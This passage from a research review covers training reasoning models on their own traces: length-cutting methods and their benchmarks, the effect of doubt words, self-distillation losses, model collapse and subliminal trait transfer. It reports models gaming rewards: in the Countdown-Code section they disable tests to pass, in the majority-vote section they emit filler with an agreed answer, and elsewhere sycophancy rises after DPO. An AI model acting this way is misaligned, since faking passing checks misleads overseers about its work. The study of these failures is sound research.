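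Yao and colleagues tested self-rewriting against GRPO and five methods that shorten traces. ShorterBetter rewards responses whose length is close to that of the shortest correct one. LPO prefers short responses to long ones, and TOPS prefers the shortest correct response among samples written with different levels of effort. The cells give average accuracy and tokens over their four tests:

| Method | Schedule | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
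|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Online | 66.9% / 3,869 | 75.8% / 3,681 | 78.2% / 3,887 |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty | Online | 65.3% / 3,101 | 76.3% / 2,451 | 78.2% / 2,827 |
| Arora–Zanette penalty | Online | 65.2% / 3,209 | 76.0% / 2,539 | 78.5% / 2,952 |
| ShorterBetter | Online | 66.4% / 3,211 | 74.8% / 2,520 | 78.0% / 2,929 |
| LPO | Offline | 65.2% / 2,964 | 74.3% / 2,655 | 77.5% / 3,159 |
| TOPS | Offline | 64.6% / 2,826 | 73.6% / 2,204 | 77.8% / 2,456 |
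| Self-rewriting | Online | 66.2% / 2,835 | 76.5% / 2,217 | 78.8% / 2,293 |

Self-rewriting's main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. For each model, it used 10% to 22% fewer than the most accurate of the five competing methods, and their accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points.

On the 4B model, the offline methods scored lowest, about two points below the two penalties. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence for online training, but they trained LPO and TOPS with SimPO instead of GRPO and with a learning rate one third as high. They also argue that offline methods shorten traces too much on science questions and too little on easy ones. The 8B results don't support this for TOPS, which cut traces by 44% on the science test GPQA-Diamond and by 38% on the easier ARC-Challenge, while self-rewriting cut them by 50% and 39%.

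Zhang and colleagues compared TokenSqueeze with two offline methods and one online penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Some rivals have token counts only for all responses or only for correct ones:

| Method | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: all tokens | AIME 2024: correct only | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: all tokens | MATH-500: correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 13,337 | 7,543 | 92.8% | 4,190 | 3,638 |
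| Kimi k1.5 rule with DPO | 51.2% | 9,221 | 5,249 | 88.2% | 2,298 | 1,698 |
| *DAST* | 53.3% | – | 6,339 | 92.6% | – | 2,802 |
| Arora–Zanette penalty | 56.0% | 10,768 | – | 92.3% | 3,259 | – |
| TokenSqueeze | 57.5% | 9,189 | 5,157 | 92.4% | 2,045 | 1,773 |

TokenSqueeze matched the online penalty's accuracy on MATH-500 with 37% fewer tokens. It was 1.5 points more accurate on AIME 2024 with 15% fewer.

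### Why the tables don't settle the ranking

Reported results for the Arora–Zanette penalty vary between papers. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 56.0% with 10,768 tokens in Zhang and colleagues' table, but 51.9% with 7,464 tokens in Liu and colleagues'. The penalty's strength is adjustable, and Arora and Zanette present a family of models with different trade-offs. Their headline 7B model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, with slightly higher accuracy. A fair test would compare a new method with the penalty across its full range of strengths, because the choice of a single strength can decide the result.

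The surrounding algorithm can also change the penalty's strength. If every response in a group is correct, all differences in reward are proportional to α. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which is also proportional to α, so α cancels and even a tiny penalty gets full weight on those problems. Arora and Zanette compare each reward with the average of the others and don't divide, so the value of α still matters. Yao and colleagues ran the penalty inside GRPO, where it may act more strongly on easy problems than its designers intended.

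The studies also differ in their token limits for training. Yao and colleagues cut off traces at 12,288 tokens in training but allowed 32,768 in tests. They mention this cutoff when reporting that even plain GRPO shortened output in their runs. With a limit of 30,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO changed output length by less than 2% for three models and increased it by 12% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Zhang and colleagues trained on prompts and responses of up to 9,000 tokens in total.

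The papers also differ in who ran the rival methods. Yao and colleagues ran all of theirs, using common settings without an extensive search, which is even-handed but may not suit every method. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the Kimi k1.5 rule, but the *DAST* scores in the table above appear to come from the *DAST* paper. Liu and colleagues ran every rival except S-GRPO, and one of their baseline scores looks wrong. GRPO lowered the 14B model's MATH-500 score from 93.5% to 84.0%, while every other method kept it above 92%. That score lowers GRPO's average by about two points. None of the three papers tests its method against either of the other two, so the evidence isn't enough to rank self-rewriting, ThoughtFold and TokenSqueeze.

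### What the training costs

Online training is slow mainly because the model must keep generating text. Oh and colleagues compared training times on two H200 GPUs. Future policy approximation reached 73% on MATH-500 after about three hours, one for generating data and two for training. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach similar accuracy.

The saving grows when researchers reuse the data. Ten offline runs with different settings would take 21 hours, one for generation and 20 for training, compared with 170 hours for ten such DAPO runs. But reuse is limited because the stored responses come from one model and become less representative of its output as it changes.

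Semi-online training avoids some of the waiting for responses, because separate machines can generate them all in parallel between refreshes while training continues. DPO also needs only two responses per prompt in memory for each update, while GRPO needs a whole group.

Editing adds different amounts of work:

- **Self-rewriting** takes about 10% more time than GRPO. Yao and colleagues keep the cost low by generating rewrites in the same batch as ordinary responses.
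- **ThoughtFold** has a cost that Liu and colleagues call negligible, but they give no figure, and their remark accompanies a description of the attention scores. The search also has to generate answers. With 1,024 traces in a batch and up to 32 test answers per trace, its first phase could require almost 33,000 short answers.
- ***CLORE*** sends each correct trace to an editor. The prompt that Wu and colleagues use asks for the edited text in full and tells the editor to keep most of the original. The editor therefore has to generate much of the trace again.
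- **TokenSqueeze** needs about a day of training on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. Its search for shorter steps comes before that.

Offline training isn't always cheap, then, although the short, selection-only runs of Hong and colleagues took about 10 GPU-hours.

### More ability, or more reliability?

A model's average score can rise because it solves new problems or because it more reliably solves ones it could already solve. For example, if its chance of solving a problem rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts barely changes, from 99.8% to nearly 100%. But its chance of succeeding all four times doubles, from 41% to 81%.

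Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sequent-Prover*. They trained models to translate questions into logical formulas, check the formulas with the program Z3, and revise them if necessary. A teacher model wrote the training traces, so the data were not self-generated. SFT used traces with a correct answer and a meaningful formal check. DPO then trained the models to prefer those traces to failed or poorly supported ones.

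The 4-billion-parameter model attempted 7,254 problems four times each:

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 of the problems at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the SFT model solved another 8. On this evidence, preference training mostly made the model more reliable. But nearly every problem was already solvable, which left little room to show new ability, and many questions were multiple choice.

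A smaller test used five harder benchmarks, which left more room for improvement. DPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts from 71.5% to 71.8%, and the share solved all four times from 40.9% to 43.9%. Ganguly and colleagues also tested continued SFT with the same amount of computation as DPO. That model solved 44.0% of problems all four times, so extra training may explain DPO's gain in consistency. DPO still had higher average accuracy, at 60.3% against 59.1%.

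Four attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all four attempts 66% of the time. The SFT model solved 93% of the problems that the untrained 4B model had missed in all four attempts, but the untrained model may have been able to solve some of those with more attempts.

### Does online training forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than SFT when both did equally well on a new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models on that task. Their explanation is that online training strengthens responses the model already samples, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while SFT can pull the model towards text much further from what it would generate.

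They compared reinforcement learning with SFT, not with DPO. If the explanation holds for preference training, pairs selected from a model's own samples should cause less forgetting than heavily rewritten ones, but the comparisons above don't test that.

Online training can also lower performance, because the choice and order of tasks can outweigh the benefit of fresh samples. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. A model that had first reached 58.7 through mathematics training dropped to 33.3 after the chat training. Training on chat first and then mathematics worked much better, giving 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval. Training on both kinds of prompt at once gave 57.3 and 65.6.

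### Preference stages in released models

Developers can combine offline preference learning with online reinforcement learning. The pipeline for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a verifier. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made its reasoning model worse, but pairing those traces with much weaker ones produced a useful signal for DPO. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either.

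The weaker traces in Olmo's pairs came from Qwen3-0.6B, so the pairs were not self-generated. Kimi k1.5 and Sky-T1-Flash are closer to the methods in this report. Zhang and colleagues write that both used the shortest correct responses from a pool of samples. Offline losses are also used in industry. Oh and colleagues note that LG AI Research adopted SimPER, a special case of the simple offline update above.

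Preference training can fail for reasons unrelated to the preference pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Olmo's reasoning pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it was after SFT, although the same recipe did not reduce the accuracy of an ordinary dense model. The developers had configured the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts for higher learning rates. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

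What a model learns in a preference stage can persist through later online training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's view, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

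## Does shorter, tidier reasoning lose something the model needs?

It can, especially on hard problems unlike those in the training data. Words that look like filler, such as "wait" and "perhaps", sometimes mark the point where a model reconsiders a conclusion it reached too early. In one experiment, training on correct traces with few such words cut a model's accuracy by more than half. But some of the methods described so far halve the length of traces with almost no loss of accuracy.

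### What an expression of doubt can do

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic verbalization" for the expression of uncertainty during reasoning, such as "Wait, is that correct?" The term covers any wording that expresses doubt, but not a "Hmm" that merely opens a routine sentence.

A visible contradiction, such as a negative length, gives a model a reason to recheck its work. But many wrong traces contain no contradiction, because each line follows from an earlier mistake. In those traces, only a doubt raised without evidence of an error can prompt a check. In four reasoning models, such doubts triggered 22% to 35% of the self-corrections that led to a right answer.

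Kim and colleagues also claim that a doubt the model doesn't write down can't affect what it writes next. This is too strong, because these models carry internal computations forward from earlier positions as well as the words themselves. Their proof that occasional doubts are enough has a similar weakness. It bounds the expected number of tokens before uncertainty about the answer falls to a level η:

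$$\text{expected tokens} \le \frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

H₀ is the average uncertainty at the start, ρ is the minimum chance that the next token expresses doubt, and δ is the least uncertainty that each such token removes. If uncertainty has to fall from 2 to 0.5, one token in 100 expresses doubt, and each of those tokens removes 0.1, the bound is 1,500 tokens. But the proof assumes that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty by at least δ, and a model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

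Kim and colleagues took incorrect traces from two base models, cut them off at various points, and let the models continue. When they inserted a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", the models went on to reach the right answer in around 15% of the failed attempts. Without an inserted phrase, the models corrected almost none of the traces that were cut 90% of the way through. The experiment used only incorrect traces, so it doesn't show how often the same phrase would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

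When GPT-5 judged a sample of unprompted doubts from the reasoning models, only 24% on average came when the model was on a wrong path. An editor that could identify the other three quarters or so could delete them without losing a correction.

### Correct traces that made a model worse

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), the same group (Kim, Luo and colleagues) studied what happens when a model writes its traces while it can see a solution. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it solved in an eighth to a half of its attempts, and counted its uses of ten uncertainty words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

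| Added to the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The traces written with a full solution in view had fewer uncertainty words even for their length. To see whether this mattered, Kim and colleagues used SFT to train the model on two sets of its own traces. Each set had 800 traces, all with correct answers:

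| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written from the problem alone, about 12,000 tokens each | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view, about 2,000 tokens each | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues explain that the guided traces are short because the model writing them already has the solution and doesn't need to search for it. The trained model learns to write as if it had a solution, but it has none at test time. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expressions of doubt, because the guided traces are also a sixth as long and may contain steps that make sense only to a reader who has seen the solution.

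Kim and colleagues' companion paper removes the solution from the experiment. They told each model to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt", kept 800 correct traces, and trained the model on them. AIME 2024 accuracy fell in all five models:

| Model | Before | After | Drop in problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
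| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |

The direction is consistent, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The smallest drops are only two problems, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that AIME scores can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.3% at temperature 0 and 6.7% in one of the temperature 0.7 settings, a gap as large as the reported effect.

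A mismatch in temperature could also exaggerate the 32B model's loss. The paper reports each untrained model at its better temperature, but it used temperature 0 for models fine-tuned on a different dataset. If it also tested the models trained to suppress doubt at 0, the fair comparison for the 32B model would be between the untrained model's lower score at that temperature, 50.0%, and the trained model's 43.3%.

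Kim and colleagues also blocked nine uncertainty words while two of the distilled models were answering, without retraining them. Accuracy fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes used substitutes such as "hold on". By contrast, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that a similar ban made reasoning more efficient while keeping performance acceptable. Both bans are weak tests of the theory, since a model can still express doubt in other words.

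### Training against expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues then trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems with either GRPO or self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher is given a correct solution or feedback on an attempt. On AIME 2024, GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with a full solution lowered it by about 40% in relative terms. The relative loss was 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy fell less when the teacher was given the solution without its reasoning trace.

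GPT-5.4 counted expressions of uncertainty, including longer phrases, and found an average of 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. But with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, GRPO shortened responses and reduced the number of uncertainty words while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed roughly stable, so some of that model's uncertainty words were unnecessary.

One AIME problem shows how a missing check can lead to a wrong answer. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. Both trained models found that the digits in each column must sum to 9. The SDPO model stopped there and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The GRPO model also used the condition on the column numbers, which forces the top-row digits to sum to 8, and got the correct answer, 45.

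A teacher model that is given the solution has little need to reconsider, so it assigns lower probability to words that express doubt. Kaur and colleagues scored fixed traces with two Qwen3-8B teachers, only one of which was given answer information. In a trace that ended with a wrong answer, the informed teacher discouraged "But wait", which might have started a correction. It also discouraged "Maybe" in another trace that reached the right answer.

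They then used these teachers to train Qwen3-1.7B. Its average accuracy over three competition tests rose from 37.2% to 39.2% with the uninformed teacher but fell to 35.0% with the informed one. Its use of "wait" fell from 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens to 3.79 with the uninformed teacher and 2.54 with the informed one. In both cases the student learned from traces of at most 4,096 tokens, so short training traces can't be the only cause of the loss.

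The most direct test penalises the words themselves. During GRPO, Kim and colleagues replaced the advantage A of every uncertainty word with

$$\tilde{A} = \min(A,\,-0.5)$$

In the example from the start of this report, with three correct responses and one wrong one, the advantage of "wait" in a correct trace would go from 0.58 to −0.5. The model then wrote shorter traces and became less accurate, though the damage was milder than with SDPO. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but "check", "might" and "likely" also have ordinary uses in mathematics. Penalising equally common neutral words would show how much of the loss came from disrupting the text in general.

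Length alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit of longer reasoning. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, using teachers with reasoning on or off. Output grew by 155% with the reasoning teacher and 144% with the non-reasoning teacher, but average accuracy rose from 15.8% to 19.6% with the reasoning teacher and fell to 15.2% with the non-reasoning teacher. For the 4B model, the share of responses containing "wait" rose from 32% to 47% with the reasoning teacher and fell to 18% with the non-reasoning teacher. This is only suggestive, because a reasoning teacher may pass on other useful habits too.

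Kaur and colleagues' results from five reasoning models suggest that fewer expressions of doubt don't fully explain why accuracy falls after self-distillation with a solution. This training lowered the models' average accuracy by 0.8 to 6.4 points and made their traces 21% shorter, but backtracking words fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. The models lost accuracy mainly when they could use more than 30,000 tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as before or better. Kaur and colleagues therefore don't claim that suppressed doubt caused the loss.

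### Why chemistry improved and mathematics got worse

SDPO also shortened traces in chemistry, but accuracy rose faster than with GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same types. A model that has learned a procedure for each type has little need to check whether it chose the right one. The mathematics problems are far more varied, and AIME requires methods that the training problems may not have covered.

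To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and cut output length by a factor of up to eight. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, however, SDPO hurt performance most when trained on the fewest problems.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found the same pattern in the chemistry result itself. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry and tested it in five domains:

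| Training | Chemistry | Biology | Materials | Physics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 30.5% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 57.9% |
| SDPO | 77.7% | 27.1% | 36.0% | 46.6% | 30.6% |
| GRPO | 68.9% | 31.1% | 62.3% | 60.3% | 59.1% |

SDPO won on chemistry but lost an average of 16.6 points elsewhere. Its gains in programming were similarly narrow. Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO improved by 23.1 points on problems it had trained on but lost 2.5 on new ones, while training with GRPO gained 3.7 on those. Shortening the reasoning is therefore safer on a narrow task only if the model will do nothing else.

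Kim and colleagues' other explanation is how much the teacher knows. Kaur and colleagues' results support it, since a teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw a full solution. But this explanation doesn't account for a result from Adhinarta and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, using a teacher with reasoning on. The model's average accuracy on three competition tests, also with reasoning off, rose from 19.3% to 44.6% when the teacher saw only the problem, and to 33.1% when it also saw the solution. Accuracy was about the same, 33.2%, when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, although that result varied a lot between runs.

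An unrelated solution contains no information about the answer, so knowing the answer can't explain that loss. Any tidy solution in the prompt may make the teacher's style less exploratory. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, also found that teachers given only the problem often matched or beat those also given its solution. The largest gains came when a reasoning teacher trained a non-reasoning student.

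### Why other methods lose so little

One possible reason is that they cut less. When Kim and colleagues' model could see a full solution, its traces were 86% shorter than its ordinary ones and had 95% fewer uncertainty words. Self-rewriting and ThoughtFold mostly removed between a third and three fifths of the text. Sang and colleagues came closest to testing whether the amount cut matters. Their milder request for brevity reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 by less, but it also included an instruction for the teacher to keep a final check, so it changed what the model cut as well as how much.

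Both of Kim and colleagues' SFT experiments used only correct traces, so filtering for correctness doesn't explain the difference. Restricting edits to easy problems, as self-rewriting does, may help a little. Yao and colleagues and Hong and colleagues each tested this restriction and found that it changed accuracy by about a point at most, but neither comparison included AIME, where a loss would be easier to see.

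A reward for correct answers matters more, since ThoughtFold lost about five points without GRPO. But such a reward isn't enough to prevent harm. The model in Kim and colleagues' penalty experiment and the one that got worse on AIME 2025 in *Correct, Concise and Complete* were both still learning from correct answers. Length penalties can also encourage shortcuts that a reward for the final answer won't detect. The section on checking the reasoning covers these shortcuts.

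The best-tested safeguard is to keep more reasoning on hard problems. DAST's token budget and TokenSqueeze's selection rule both do this, and both gave better results on AIME 2024 than always preferring the shortest correct trace. TokenSqueeze's comparison is stronger evidence because DAST also trained on incorrect traces, which may explain some of its improvement.

Some losses show up only on harder tests. Sang and colleagues' 8B model lost accuracy on AIME 2025 but none on MATH-500. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs with reasoning off, SDPO raised accuracy on AMC 2023 from 67% to 73% with about half the tokens, but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 25% to 23%. Self-rewriting has no AIME results, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed. Easy tests can't explain ThoughtFold's results, since Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy on AIME 2025. Severe losses show up on easier tests too. Training on the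 solution-guided traces lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 27 points.

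## What can go wrong when a model trains on its own output?

Self-training can narrow the range of solutions a model produces, reinforce bad reasoning that a filter missed, and pass on unwanted traits through traces that look sound. The most severe failures come from replacing the verifier with a majority vote over the model's own answers. Accuracy can then rise for hundreds of updates before collapsing. Hidden traits usually have weaker effects but are harder to filter out.

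### How a rare method disappears

Suppose a model solves a type of problem with algebra in 95% of its traces and with a diagram in 5%, and both methods work. In each round, developers sample 20 traces and train the model until it reproduces the sample's mix of methods. The chance that none of the 20 uses a diagram is 0.95^20, or 36%, in which case the model never uses one again. The diagram's share can also rise by chance, but the model eventually uses only one method, with a 95% chance that it is algebra. On average, the chance that two random traces use different methods falls from 9.5% to 3.4% after 20 rounds.

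Selecting for brevity removes diagrams faster than this random drift does. If traces with diagrams are always longer than those without, and developers keep only the shortest of 16, they will keep a diagram only when all 16 traces contain one, so the method would almost certainly vanish in the first round.

Average accuracy can hide the loss of a rarely used method, so researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose an unusual problem can be solved only by drawing a diagram. A model that solves it this way in 5% of its attempts has a pass@64 of 96%. If that share falls to 0.1%, pass@64 drops to 6%, but single-attempt accuracy on the problem falls by only 4.9 points. A small gain on ordinary problems would more than offset that in the average.

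Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated training on model-written data can degrade a model's output distribution, which is called model collapse. In response, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it. In the example, if half of every training set comes from the original mix, the diagram's share can't fall below 2.5%. Feng and colleagues (2025) argued for verifying synthetic data before training on it. Verification keeps errors from building up, but it wouldn't stop the diagram's share from shrinking, because the algebra is correct too.

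It is less clear how far this applies to reasoning models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) calls it an open question whether findings about collapse carry over from imitation to reinforcement learning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen what a model already does unless developers broaden its exploration. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, preference training didn't lower the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, but the training traces came from a teacher, not from the model being trained.

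### A few bad traces in a filtered dataset

STaR's filter kept lucky guesses along with sound reasoning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a few bad traces can do. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and write the expression into a program file, which a second file tests. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by making the test pass every time.

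OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote 16,000 traces, of which 15,599 passed the test. It had cheated in about 1.2% of those. After SFT on this filtered set, other models still almost never cheated. When GRPO then rewarded them for passing the test, some learned to cheat within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, although it had not learned to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without SFT first. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, with or without SFT.

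The traces also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. This isn't self-training, since o4-mini wrote the traces, but a filter on a model's own traces has the same weakness wherever a response can pass the check without solving the problem. Math problems with stored answers have fewer such loopholes than code the model can edit.

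### Letting the model vote on its own answers

Some methods use no stored answers and instead reward whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose the correct answer is 45, but five of eight attempts end in 48 and only three in 45. With GRPO, majority voting gives the wrong traces an advantage of 0.77 and the correct ones −1.29. A verifier would give them −0.77 and 1.29 respectively. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states more generally that continued training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

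The method can still work well for a while, because a capable model's most common answer is often correct. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 attempts per problem. With two sets of training problems, the model's peak accuracy on held-out competition tests matched what it reached when trained with the real answers. With a third, harder set, called DAPO like the algorithm, it reached about three quarters of that level.

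On the harder set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the voting reward shot up. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The reward rose because it measured only whether the model's attempts agreed with one another, and these attempts always agreed.

A collapsed model can still write sensible reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, also trained on majority votes. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. Both responses earned the full reward because every other attempt had also ended in 0.

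Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with real answers to just 1% of the problems.
- They took all the votes from the untrained model before training began. These labels contain the original model's mistakes, but they can't drift as the model changes. Accuracy was comparable and training was more stable.
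- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, and found that they could pick these by how strongly the votes agreed, without knowing any answers.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) checks answers to a question against answers to a rephrased version. Vote accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting.

According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the conditions under which label-free training works are unsettled. The paper also cites work in which such training reinforced a model's own preferences. Similarly, a model that judges its own edited traces may give high scores to wording it would have chosen itself. Yao and colleagues reduce that risk by having a verifier check the answers, but this check doesn't measure whether the wording is better.

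### Traits that travel in harmless text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In one version, a teacher model with a strong liking for an animal continues lists of numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers and train a student model on them. The student then names the teacher's favourite animal more often than before. The researchers also used code and reasoning traces as training text.

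A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Both parameters start at 0. The model's output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Fine-tuning one copy sets b to 1 and makes it the teacher, so its output on number prompts is also 1. A second copy, the student, is trained to match that output. Gradient descent raises the student's a and b equally until each reaches 0.5. The student therefore ends up with half of the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers.

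Now suppose the student began as a different model, whose output on number prompts is a − b. Matching the teacher's output gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so the student's preference for owls decreases.

More generally, let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix of how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each parameter. If the loss is squared error, the first update to a student that starts from the original model is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its dot product with the teacher's change is

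$$\Delta \cdot (J^{\top} J \Delta) = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Training therefore never starts by moving the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This argument fails if the student and teacher started from different models, because the difference between their outputs then reflects more than Δ.

In experiments, a shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how often a student became more likely to name that animal than every student in a control group:

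| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A teacher model can pass on a trait through how often each number appears in its lists, so checking each list for suspicious content would not reveal it. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

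Self-training meets the condition of a shared starting model almost by definition. But under the formula, nothing transfers if Δ is zero, so training a model on unfiltered samples from an identical copy can't give it a new trait. The model that writes the traces has to differ in some way from the model that learns from them. In STaR, a later version of the model writes the traces on which the original trains. In ConPress and self-rewriting, the model writes the traces with a prompt that the trained model won't see. Along with brevity or tidiness, the trained model could pick up any other trait that the prompt brings out.

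Transfer can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found transfer only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. Transfer also depended on the add-on's size. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million.

The system prompt also affects how often a model shows a preference it picked up in training. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. Nief and colleagues then trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Afterward, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

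A trait can last through many rounds of training on model output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated. They repeated the process, training each new copy on the previous copy's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, and the rate fell to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten. They chose two of their three starting teachers because unusually many of those teachers' outputs passed the filter, so other teachers might not pass the trait on as well.

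Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still showed a shift towards the owl preference. A behavioural test run without that prompt would have missed the trait.

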